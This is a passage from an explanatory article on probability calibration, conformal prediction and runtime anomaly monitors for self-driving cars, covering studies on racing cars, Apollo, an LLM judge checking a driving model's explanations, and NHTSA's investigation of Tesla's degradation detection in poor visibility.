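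A real planner has more than two options. Dietterich's lecture slides, *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, describe the general rule, which is to calculate the expected loss of every available action, including asking a person, and choose the action with the smallest. Suppose the car can also slow down, with a loss of 0.2 if the road is clear and 9 if the object is solid. Slowing then has the lowest expected loss when the probability of a solid object is between about 0.2% and 8%, so the car would slow down whether the network reported 0.5% or 3%. A middle option like this can make calibration errors matter less.

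### How temperature scaling works

Temperature scaling is the usual way to correct a network's probabilities after training:

1. Train the network as usual and then leave it unchanged.
2. Run it on a calibration set, which is a collection of labelled images that it did not train on. Record its raw outputs, called logits, one for each label.
3. Divide all the logits by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, and convert the results to probabilities.
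4. Choose the $T$ that gives the right labels the highest probabilities overall, by minimising the average of $-\log p$ for the right label.
5. Use that $T$ for every new image.

If $z_k$ is the logit for label $k$, the corrected probability is

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them apart.

In the braking example, the network has two labels, "clear" and "solid". When it reports a 0.5% probability for "solid", the logit for "clear" is 5.29 higher than the logit for "solid". Dividing both logits by a temperature of 1.52 reduces this difference to 3.48, which raises the probability of "solid" to 3%. The car now brakes, although "clear" is still much more likely. Temperature scaling can therefore change what the car does without changing any predicted label.

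Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, so the labels keep their order. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that it is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes the network's chosen label. With two labels, it also preserves the order of images from least to most dangerous, but with more labels it may not. Suppose one image gets 60% and 40% for two labels, and another gets 65% for one label and 1% for each of 35 others. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become 55% and 19%, so the first image now has the more confident prediction.

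An engineer could also leave the probabilities uncorrected and move the threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that this works equally well as long as higher reported probabilities always go with higher true frequencies. With a temperature of 1.52, a corrected 1% corresponds to a reported 0.09%, so the car could brake whenever the reported probability exceeds 0.09%. This saves no effort, since the engineer needs the same calibration data to find the threshold as to find the temperature.

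Temperature scaling works very well on familiar data for such a simple method. Guo and colleagues used it on a 110-layer network for CIFAR-100 and reduced the expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. They also tried matrix scaling, which raised the error to 25.5%. Temperature scaling fits only one number, while matrix scaling fits about 10,000 when there are 100 classes, and they had only 5,000 images to fit them on.

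Fitting a single temperature can still go wrong if the calibration set is too easy. Mattei and Loureiro point out that if the network makes no mistakes on the calibration set, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every prediction into a certainty. A developer who calibrated on a few hundred frames from a sunny, empty road could therefore make the network more overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping the temperature at 1 or above, so that the correction can never raise the network's confidence.

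### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction produces a set of labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. In its simplest form, the developer scores each image in a calibration set, for example by subtracting the probability that the network gave to the right label from one. With 999 images and a 95% target, the cutoff is the 950th smallest score. For a new image, the set includes every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

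If the cutoff is 0.92, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 8%. A network that gives the foggy trailer 55% for "road sign", 30% for "lorry" and less than 8% for each other label would return only the first two.

The method relies on the images being exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 999 calibration images and the new one is equally likely. The new image's score then has the same chance of taking any of the 1,000 ranks, so it is among the lowest 950 with a probability of at least 95%. In general, for a permitted error rate $\alpha$,

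$$P\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

where $X_{n+1}$ is the new image, $Y_{n+1}$ its right label and $C$ the set. The network doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated, but a poor one will produce larger sets. With too little data the sets become useless. By the formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a 99% guarantee with fewer than 99 calibration examples returns every possible label for every image.

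This guarantee holds on average over both the calibration data and the new image. In an example from *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020), predictions at the 95% level will include the true outcome for about 95 of 100 new patients. The 95% level isn't guaranteed for any particular patient or type of patient. If 1% of a car's frames are foggy, its prediction sets could miss the right label in every foggy frame and still reach 95% coverage overall by including it in 96% of the others. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) warns that coverage may be much lower than the stated level on hard inputs.

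Ideally the guarantee would hold for each input separately. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that no method can do this exactly without assumptions about the data. According to *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), the only sets that would achieve it are degenerate, so they would be useless to a planner. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) offers a compromise in which coverage must hold over a class of conditions chosen in advance. A developer could include fog in that class, but would have to anticipate it and collect enough foggy frames.

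The guarantee also doesn't account for how harmful each error would be. If the network gives "lorry" a 3% probability, the set in the example leaves it out, although the car should stop under the braking rule. The guarantee no longer applies if a car calibrated in sunshine drives into fog, because this breaks the assumption of exchangeability.

### Why calibration fails on unfamiliar data

Temperature scaling has the same weakness. Guo and colleagues assumed that the training, calibration and test images all came from the same distribution, and the fitted temperature corrects the network's usual overconfidence on that distribution. In fog the network makes more mistakes, but its confidence may not fall to match, and a fixed temperature can't correct for the difference. If 10% of the shapes that the network rates 0.5% likely to be solid in fog are in fact solid, the correction that was right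 on clear days still gives 3%.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) calibrated ImageNet classifiers on clean images and tested them under 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities. The median expected calibration error was 10.2% with no correction, 7.2% with temperature scaling and 3.2% with an ensemble of ten networks. In the worst quarter of each method's tests, the error was at least 12.9% with temperature scaling and at least 5.3% with the ensemble.

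Temperature scaling still helped on unfamiliar images, but much less than on familiar ones. When Ovadia and colleagues scrambled some of the input categories in another task, predicting clicks on online advertisements, temperature scaling raised the median calibration error from 9.7% to 11.3%. Ensembles did best on most of their measures, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones, which suggests that the ensembles' advantage came from averaging several networks, not from size.

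The shift doesn't have to involve damaged images. Li and Hoiem (2018), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, trained a network to recognise gender from photographs of people aged 18 to 59. On younger and older people, its predictions at 99% confidence were 12 times as likely to be wrong. They also tried replacing the fixed temperature with one that rises with a novelty score:

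$$T(x)=T_0+T_1\cdot\text{novelty}(x)$$

They had only familiar images on which to fit $T_0$ and $T_1$, however, and ensembles of calibrated networks gave the best results overall.

### Anomaly-informed calibration on a racing car

Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to a physical vehicle in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*. They used a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving racing car with a front camera, on an indoor track about 20 metres long. A network uses one camera image to predict the probability that the car will be safe up to 50 frames later. "Safe" means the car's distance from its intended path, called the cross-track error, is below a limit. An overhead camera measured this distance to produce the labels.

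Their method first averages the network's predictions over the original image and eight slightly altered copies. It then divides the logit by a temperature that depends on two anomaly scores:

$$T_{\text{eff}}=T_k\,e^{\,w_\rho\rho+w_\delta\delta}$$

$T_k$ is the ordinary temperature for predictions $k$ frames ahead. The score $\rho$ is high when a second network, trained on normal driving, reconstructs the recent images badly. The score $\delta$ is high when the steering, or the way the scene responds to it, looks unusual. If both scores are zero, the formula reduces to ordinary temperature scaling. As the scores rise, the predicted probability moves towards 50%.

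Mao and colleagues fitted the weights $w_\rho$ and $w_\delta$ on normal driving and on artificial disturbances such as computer-generated fog, frost and mismatched steering commands. They then tested the method on 22,253 frames under four real conditions held out of this data: darkness, blur, noise added to the steering and throttle commands, and delayed or frozen images. The table shows the expected calibration error, averaged over prediction distances from 5 to 50 frames.

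| Condition | No correction | Temperature scaling | Best existing method tested | Anomaly-informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 36.5% | 30.5% | 26.6% | 16.5% |
| Blur | 22.1% | 16.6% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Steering and throttle noise | 25.1% | 19.4% | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Delayed or frozen images | 25.9% | 20.6% | 18.1% | 12.7% |
| Average | 27.4% | 21.8% | 18.4% | 11.6% |

The average error was 37% lower than with the best existing method, which raises the temperature for images unlike the training images. Most of the improvement came from the image score. Averaging over altered copies alone gave an error of 16.2%, adding $\rho$ reduced it to 11.6%, and also adding $\delta$ made no significant difference. Mao and colleagues attribute this to steering faults soon pushing the car off course, so that the camera sees unfamiliar views. On a road, the image score may react too late, because the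 car has to leave its normal path first.

An error of 11.6% is still very large compared with a braking threshold of 1%, and it is barely lower than the method's 12.1% error on normal driving. A developer can also learn little about rare events from these test conditions, because 29% to 57% of the frames were unsafe.

Better calibration didn't restore the information the network had lost. Before any correction, its AUROC for telling safe frames from unsafe ones fell from 94% in normal driving to 68% in darkness. A higher temperature can move an overconfident "safe" close to 50%, but not past it to "unsafe". It also raises low estimates of danger. At a temperature of 3, a 0.5% risk becomes about 15%, so a car that brakes above 1% would brake for almost everything in an unfamiliar scene. That may be sensible in thick fog, but the car would be reacting more to the fog than to any one object.

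The label is also limited because, as Mao and colleagues acknowledge, cross-track error is a geometric stand-in for danger and does not record collisions. This measure counts a car as safe if it stays on its path towards a stopped lorry, and as unsafe if it swerves around the lorry. The 22,253 frames also came from only 37 drives on a single track, five of them with delayed images, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The result is good evidence that anomaly scores can improve calibration under conditions the developers did not train for, but Mao and colleagues never used the probabilities to control the car, so it does not show that using them would reduce crashes.

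### What good calibration can hide

A network can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless to the planner, as the earlier example of ten predictions showed. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 frames contain a solid object. A network that reports 0.5% for every frame is calibrated, but its reports never reach the 1% braking threshold. The car therefore brakes for none of the 50 objects, and the total penalty under the braking rule is 4,950.

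Another network assigns a probability of 20% to 200 of the frames, 40 of which contain an object, and about 0.1% to the other 9,800, which contain the remaining ten. The car makes 160 needless stops and misses ten objects, for a loss of 160 + 990 = 1,150. Both networks have zero calibration error, so the whole reduction in loss comes from better distinguishing frames that contain an object from those that don't.

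A network can also be calibrated on average but underestimate the risk in some conditions. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 frames a 0.8% probability of containing a solid object, and eight of them do, so it is perfectly calibrated over the whole set. If 900 of the frames are clear and contain one object, while the other 100 are foggy and contain seven, the true risk in fog is 7%. The car drives on in all 1,000 frames. In the foggy frames, this produces a loss of 7 × 99 = 693, compared with 93 if the car had braked.

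Moving the threshold doesn't help, because stopping for all 1,000 frames would cost more than stopping for none. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the spread of true risks behind a single reported number the grouping loss, and show that recalibration can't remove it. The network has to separate the foggy frames from the clear ones, either through further training or through multicalibration, which corrects the probabilities within many overlapping groups of inputs. (The same problem arises when the groups are groups of people.)

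Standard calibration scores are particularly weak at low probabilities. Guo and colleagues, like Mao and colleagues, used 15 equal bins, each nearly seven percentage points wide. A 0.5% risk and a 3% risk fall in the same bin, although the car should brake only for the 3% risk. Narrower bins need more data. If the true risk is 1%, a sample of 100 frames will contain no solid object about 37% of the time.

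A planner also needs the risk of a whole manoeuvre, which calibrated probabilities for each frame don't provide. Suppose a manoeuvre lasts 50 frames, and the car has a true 0.1% chance of being in danger in each one. If danger always occurs in all 50 frames or in none, the risk for the manoeuvre is 0.1%. If the frames are independent, it is about 4.9%. With a 1% threshold for the manoeuvre, the car should continue in the first case and brake in the second, even though the probabilities for each frame are the same. The racing-car predictor has the same limitation because it estimates whether the car will be safe at a given future frame, not whether it will stay safe until then.

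### Trusted probabilities and safety margins

An engineer who doubts a network's probabilities can allow for error by setting the braking threshold below 1%, perhaps at 0.2%. The car would then brake for a shape that the network rates at 0.5% but whose true risk is 3%. After seeing good calibration results, the engineer might raise the threshold to 1% to avoid many needless stops. On familiar roads this would be the right decision, because needless stops can also cause harm, including collisions from behind. But if the calibration fails in fog, the car would drive on where the lower threshold would have made it stop, so the calibration work would have made it less safe in those conditions.

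None of the calibration experiments described above measured what engineers do with better probabilities. Guo et al. and Ovadia et al. scored predictions, and Mao et al. left connecting their method to the car's controls for future work. The concern about margins is therefore a plausible argument about incentives that these experiments neither support nor refute. A direct test would compare a developer's braking thresholds and following distances, and the car's record in unusual conditions, before and after the developer adopted a new calibration method. Until a developer has such a comparison, basing the margin on the worst condition tested would be safer than basing it on the average. For the racing car, that means planning for the 16.5% error in darkness instead of the 11.6% average.

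## What anomaly detectors catch and miss

The racing car used anomaly scores to make its probabilities more cautious, but most anomaly detectors raise an alarm instead. Whether the alarm is useful depends on what the score measures and how often real danger occurs.

### How the main scores work

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline score is the maximum softmax probability, the highest probability the network assigns to any label. It needs no extra training and almost no computation. But softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall size.

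The energy score keeps that information:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for label $k$, and a higher energy suggests a less familiar image. Suppose a network gives one image logits of 12, 7 and 7, and another image logits of 5, 0 and 0. The top probability is 98.7% for both, so the softmax baseline gives them the same score. Their energies are −12.0 and −5.0, so an energy detector could flag the second image. Using energy helps only if unfamiliar images produce smaller logits, which they don't always do.

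Feature distance ignores the labels. Before a network computes its logits, it converts the image into a long list of numbers called features. A typical detector works like this:

1. Run the training images through the network and store their features.
2. Compute the features of the new image.
3. Measure the distance from these to the stored features, for example to the fifth-nearest set.
4. Flag the image if the distance is large.

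Reconstruction error, the most useful score on the racing car, needs an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. If $g(x)$ is the rebuilt image, the score is

$$s(x)=\|x-g(x)\|^2$$

This score can fail in fog because a nearly blank grey frame has little detail and can be easy to rebuild, even for a network trained only on clear days.

### Finding odd objects in street scenes

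Early tests of these scores used small photographs. Blum, Sarlin and colleagues introduced *Fishyscapes*, the first public benchmark for finding anomalies in street scenes, with data from 2019. A detector must score every pixel, so it has to locate the anomaly as well as detect that there is one.

One part of Fishyscapes consists of 1,000 street photographs with animals, furniture and other objects pasted in. Another uses 275 real photographs of road hazards, which help to expose detectors that merely recognise signs of image editing. A third adds new objects from the web every three months. Blum and colleagues kept most of the test images hidden because a developer who knew the anomalies could train a detector to recognise only those.

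They ranked detectors by average precision, which is the share of flagged pixels that are truly anomalous, averaged over the possible thresholds. About 2.4% of the pixels in the pasted images are anomalous, so random guessing would score about 2.4% on this measure but 50% on AUROC. None of the methods they tested was accurate enough for safety-critical use. In one example, the network confidently labelled a dog as road, which is the kind of error a softmax threshold can't catch.

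Fishyscapes is now mainly of historical interest, and it covers only one kind of problem. Newer driving benchmarks cover bad predictions, missed people and impending collisions.

### Unfamiliar objects, degraded sensing and model errors

People often use "anomaly detection" for three different problems, but a monitor that detects one may be useless for the others. The first is an unfamiliar object, such as the underside of a trailer when the training data contained nothing like it. The second is degraded sensing, as when fog, glare or a dirty lens obscures a scene that may otherwise be ordinary. The third is an error on a familiar object with good sensing, such as a detector missing a pedestrian on a clear day.

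*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by the evidence they use. Some check operating conditions, such as position or weather, against fixed rules. Others check the input for unfamiliar content or poor image quality before the model processes it. A third group, error monitors, examines the model's features or outputs. By this classification, softmax, energy and feature-distance methods are error monitors, although most papers present them as detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

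Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each type on a network that finds runways in aerial images. The rule-based monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle. The input monitor flagged images with unusual brightness, saturation, detail or edges, and the error monitor flagged features outside the range seen in correct detections. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

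| Monitor | Wrong results rejected (% of all images) | Correct results rejected (% of all images) | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Input | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model errors | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

If a monitor rejected images at random, about 20% of the rejected images would be ones the network got wrong. Only the error monitor did much better than that on this test. Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the network's errors but rejected 41% of the images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good results to be used in safety-critical systems.

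### Does unfamiliar mean wrong?

Dario and colleagues cite Guérin and colleagues' argument that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error. A model can handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on familiar ones, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs will raise false alarms and miss failures on familiar inputs.

The runway test supports this. When Dario and colleagues added moderate artificial fog, the network was wrong on 26% of images. The input monitor rejected 79% of the foggy images, but the network was wrong on only 25% of those rejected. The monitor detected the fog, but its alarms were no better than chance at showing which foggy images the network got wrong.

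Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, studied failures on familiar images. They tried to predict when YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, would miss a person. Three methods that measure how unusual YOLOv8's features are did little better than guessing on 2,693 ordinary photographs, with AUROCs of 52% to 54%.

Their own monitor combines YOLOv8's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. They trained it on photographs with a label that showed whether YOLOv8 had missed anyone. The monitor converts the two sets of features into lists of 64 numbers, $u$ and $v$, and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

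$$s(x)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A low value predicts a missed person. On the ordinary photographs, the AUROC was 92.9%. When the monitor's threshold was set to reject 5% of safe images, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. The monitor only warns that YOLOv8 may have missed someone. It doesn't locate the person, and a car would still have to respond to the warning.

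Zimmermann and colleagues accept that such comparisons are unfair, since their monitor learned from examples of failure while the feature-based methods saw only safe images. They also compare it with a monitor trained on the same labels but using only DINO's features, which reached 69.1%. A more conventional network that used both sets of features reached 83.7%, so the labels and the combination of features seem to matter much more than the particular formula.

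Unfamiliarity is also more informative when the change is large. The AUROC of one feature-distance method rose to 68.9% across six kinds of unusual image, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather. Another feature-based method beat the trained monitor on sketches.

A monitor that learns from past errors may also fail on new ones. On the six unusual kinds of image, YOLOv8 found an average of 29.1% of people without Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor and 34.2% in the images the monitor accepted. In bad weather, the figure rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Their results support their claim of 85% for ordinary images, but not their claim of the same figure for new kinds. In the runway test, the network was wrong on 60% of images under moderate random noise. The error monitor caught only about one in 16 of those errors, while the input monitor rejected every image.

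An anomaly detector is a poor substitute for a learned error predictor in ordinary conditions, but it can still give warning when conditions have changed so much that the error predictor is unreliable. A cautious developer might want both, but would have to handle false alarms from both.

### Why most alarms are false

A monitor that checks 10 frames a second checks 36,000 an hour. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it raises about 360 false alarms an hour. Suppose one frame in 100,000 is dangerous and the monitor catches 95% of those. The share of its alarms that are real is

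$$\frac{0.00001\times0.95}{0.00001\times0.95+0.99999\times0.01}\approx\frac{1}{1{,}050}$$

The monitor would raise about one real alarm every three hours, along with more than a thousand false ones. It is still reasonably good by the usual measures, since its AUROC must be at least 94%. Most of the alarms are false because dangerous frames are so rare. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, roughly a thousandth of what it was.

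This is why precision (the share of alarms that are real) on a balanced test set, or one made up of dangerous scenes, is a poor guide to precision on the road. How much false alarms matter depends on what each alarm triggers. A car can save 360 frames an hour for engineers to review, but it can't brake that often, and a driver who heard that many warnings would soon develop alarm fatigue.

### Waiting for several flags

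One remedy is to require three flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm. If false flags were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million, and false alarms would fall from 360 an hour to about one every 28 hours. But waiting for two more frames would delay a warning by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 110 km/h travels about six metres. The monitor would flag all of the first three dangerous frames only 86% of the time (0.95³), so some warnings would come even later.

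But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so whatever causes one false flag will often cause the next. If 1% of normal frames still get a flag, but each flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the 360 false flags an hour come in about 36 runs averaging ten frames. Of these runs, 81% last at least three frames, so the rule leaves 29 false alarms an hour. Correlation produces fewer separate alarms before the rule is applied, but it also makes the rule much less effective at removing them.

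A monitor's misses can be correlated across frames. If a hazard is in view for 30 frames and the monitor has an independent 5% chance of missing it in each one, it will almost certainly flag the hazard at least once. But if the monitor completely misses 5% of hazards, more frames won't help it catch them.

Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) provide a good test of this in *EvoEye*, where they built a collision monitor for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and ran it in a simulator. The monitor uses the latest five frames (a quarter of a second) of messages from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules to estimate whether the car will crash within three seconds. Cheng and colleagues chose thresholds that should flag 5% or 1% of safe frames, and compared raising an alarm after one flagged frame with raising it after three in a row. The counts below are calculated from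 the precision and detection rates they report.

| Drives and threshold | Crashes with an alarm: one frame | Crashes with an alarm: three frames | Safe drives with an alarm: one frame | Safe drives with an alarm: three frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 5% | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| Highway, 1% | 21 of 25 | 16 of 25 | 30 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Intersection, 5% | 98 of 99 | 91 of 99 | 26 of 33 | 18 of 33 |
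| Intersection, 1% | 64 of 99 | 55 of 99 | 4 of 33 | 2 of 33 |

At the 5% threshold, the monitor actually flagged about 7% of safe highway frames. Three false flags in a row occurred in 39 of 50 safe highway drives. Highway drives averaged about 430 frames, so if false flags were independent, this would have happened in only about one safe drive in eight.

The monitor still did much better than the alternatives. Its AUROC for single frames was 77% on the highway and 92% at the intersection, compared with 58% and 71% for a reconstruction-error monitor that read the same messages. The monitor ran in 2.5 milliseconds, and its median warning came 4.2 seconds before a crash on the highway and 2.8 seconds before one at the intersection.

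The highway figure should be read with care, because Cheng and colleagues count a frame as dangerous only in the last three seconds before a crash. By that definition, a first alarm 4.2 seconds before the crash is a false alarm. It may have been an early warning, but most safe drives also set off an alarm, so some of these warnings were probably luck. Cheng and colleagues make the same criticism of the monitors they compare theirs with.

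A detector can also take correlation into account directly. In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, Guo and Su (2026) monitor the errors in a car's predictions of other vehicles' movements. They found that these errors alternate between low and high modes even in normal driving. The estimated chance of switching at each step ranged from 15% in steady highway traffic to 91% in areas with many pedestrians. An alarm triggered by every high error would therefore produce false alarms on busy streets.

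Their detector compares pairs of successive errors with pairs from normal driving, and adds up the differences over time:

$$W_k=\max\{0,\;W_{k-1}+D_k-\zeta\}$$

$D_k$ is the difference in the latest block of 50 errors, and $\zeta$ is a small allowance for normal variation. The total $W_k$ stays near zero in normal driving and climbs when errors remain unusual. The detector raises an alarm when $W_k$ passes a threshold $b$. Guo and Su prove, under their model of the errors, that the average detection delay grows at most in proportion to $b$, while the average time between false alarms grows at least exponentially with $b$. Raising $b$ can therefore prevent many false alarms while delaying detection only slightly.

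They tested it on recordings of real traffic:

| Recordings | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% detection | Best earlier method's false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways (NGSIM) | 93% | 24% | 36% |
| Mixed city traffic (nuScenes) | 89% | 31% | 43% |
| Dense city traffic (ApolloScape) | 84% | 39% | 51% |

It also detected changes 15% to 35% sooner at a similar frequency of false alarms. These are clear improvements, but false alarm rates of 24% to 39% are still very high. Guo and Su also created the anomalies artificially, by moving vehicles' recorded paths by about half a metre on average, which more than doubled the prediction errors. Their detector has a built-in delay because it can't measure a prediction's error until the other vehicle has moved.

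### Checking a driving model's reasons against its path

Some newer driving models write a short explanation of each manoeuvre, which a monitor can also check against the planned path. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) studies Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA model that produces an explanation and a planned path for the next 6.4 seconds. If the explanation is "keep lane" but the path crosses into the next lane, something has gone wrong, even if the scene is familiar.

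Researchers collected 150 explanations and paths from a simulator built from real drives, and labelled them by hand. A third of the explanations were unreliable, usually because they described something that wasn't there, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. Only 16 of 42 explanations for lane changes were reliable, compared with 61 of 75 for staying in lane.

Among the 100 reliable explanations, 26 didn't match the path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, although most mismatches were harmless.

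Yu and colleagues automated the check by having another AI model, the judge, score how well the explanation matched the path from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raised an alarm. At first the judges were given only the car's coordinates and often misclassified a bend in the road as a lane change. Adding the car's position relative to the lane improved all four judges. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, then caught 21 of the 26 mismatches, with four false alarms among the 74 matching pairs.

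The next table shows how well several monitors found unsafe paths in the same 100 pairs.

| Monitor | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Safe paths flagged (of 91) |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, simpler autoencoder | 3 | 16 |
| Reconstruction error, variational autoencoder | 0 | 3 |
| Another road user within two seconds' reach | 4 | 33 |
| Explanation check, Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 |

Yu and colleagues adapted the reconstruction-error monitors themselves, and they say more advanced safety monitors might do better. Nine unsafe paths is also a very small sample. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, the explanation check flagged seven to ten, depending on the judge.

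A more basic limitation of the explanation check is that a path can match its explanation perfectly and still be dangerous if the explanation is wrong. Yu and colleagues removed the unreliable explanations by hand before testing the monitor, which a car couldn't do. This excluded eight of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set of 150.

Some judges were also too slow. Alpamayo makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds, but one judge took a median of 3.75 seconds to check a plan and another took 30.5 seconds. The only AI judge fast enough, at about 0.1 seconds, raised 22 false alarms among the 74 matching pairs. Yu and colleagues did not time Claude Opus 5.5.

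They also tried waiting for consecutive alarms, using one of the smaller judges on 92 of the pairs. Requiring two in a row cut false alarms from 16 to 2, but the monitor caught only 15 of 25 mismatches instead of 22. Requiring three in a row reduced the mismatches caught to 11 and removed no more false alarms. Waiting worked much better here than on the simulated highway, perhaps because the judge's answers vary from one plan to the next even when the scene hardly changes.

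### Tesla's degradation detection system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system despite its name, shows what can happen when a monitor for degraded sensing fails on the road. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the case in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. As part of that change, it developed a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. Tesla sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

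On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD was involved in a fatal crash in poor visibility. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on an improved degradation detection system the next day. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a Model Y hit and killed a pedestrian in one of them, and the other three involved Model 3s.

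By March 2026 the investigation had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to recognise common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which the warning came too late or not at all. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the monitor failed along with the system it was supposed to check.

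Tesla's analysis found that the improved system might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though not necessarily prevented them. By the same analysis, it would have made no difference to the other six. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD, and the regulator believes this could have led to under-reporting.

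On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002. It has concerns about both the original system and the updated one, and plans to examine six more recent incidents. When it upgraded the investigation, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the updated system or which cars had it.

Tesla has defended its reliance on cameras. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes an earlier post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, who wrote that "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). He also argued that people drive with their eyes. In April 2025 Tesla said a new "direct photon-counting" method eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. That might help when the sun shines into a camera, but fog and dust block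 or scatter light before it reaches the lens. Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment when NHTSA upgraded the case, according to EcoloAuto's *L’enquête de la NHTSA sur le FSD de Tesla entre dans une phase pouvant mener à un rappel*, which credits Reuters.

NHTSA's engineering analysis, the last stage before it either closes a case or seeks a recall, was still open in late July 2026. According to 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on an Electrek article, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 information requests on 2 July and set a deadline of 12 August. One request concerns an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us". Another concerns a 2024 change that turned FSD's degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound.

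Nine crashes can't show how often the system fails, because if it warned a driver in time and the driver took over, there was no crash to report. They also don't show how many radar would have prevented. To measure how well the system works, NHTSA would need to know how many times FSD cars met glare, fog or dust, how often the system warned the driver, and how many seconds before danger each warning came.

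## What the vehicle does after a warning

After a degradation warning in a Tesla, the driver decides how to respond, but an automated car must choose a fallback by itself. Every fallback takes time and creates a hazard.

### The main fallbacks

The table gives rough times for a car travelling at 40 mph (17.9 m/s). The times are based on hard braking at 7 m/s² for a stop in the lane, and gentle braking at 2 m/s² for slowing down or pulling over.

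| Fallback | Time | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Continue slowly | 4.5 seconds to slow to 20 mph | The car may still drive into the danger |
| Stop in the lane | 2.6 seconds | Another vehicle may hit it from behind |
| Pull over | At least 9 seconds, plus time to find a gap and a safe place | The car must steer through traffic while its sensing may be faulty |
| Ask a remote operator | Half an hour in one reported case | The car needs another fallback while it waits |
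| Hand over to the driver | 3 seconds in one recorded case | The driver may not be watching the road |

The remote-operator figure comes from a flood in San Francisco in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), operators tried for half an hour before they could move one robotaxi out of the way. Most requests for help probably take much less time, but a car at 40 mph covers 179 metres in ten seconds, so it can't keep driving until somebody answers.

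The handover figure comes from an Uber test drive. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents, found that the operator took control three seconds after an audible alert. She was trained and her job was to watch the system, so an ordinary driver could well take longer.

Stopping can also endanger people outside the car. The Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* describes a video of a Waymo blocking an ambulance in Austin in March 2026, near the site of a mass shooting.

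### Stopping from 40 mph

If a car travels at speed $v$, waits $t$ seconds and then brakes at a constant rate $a$, it stops after

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

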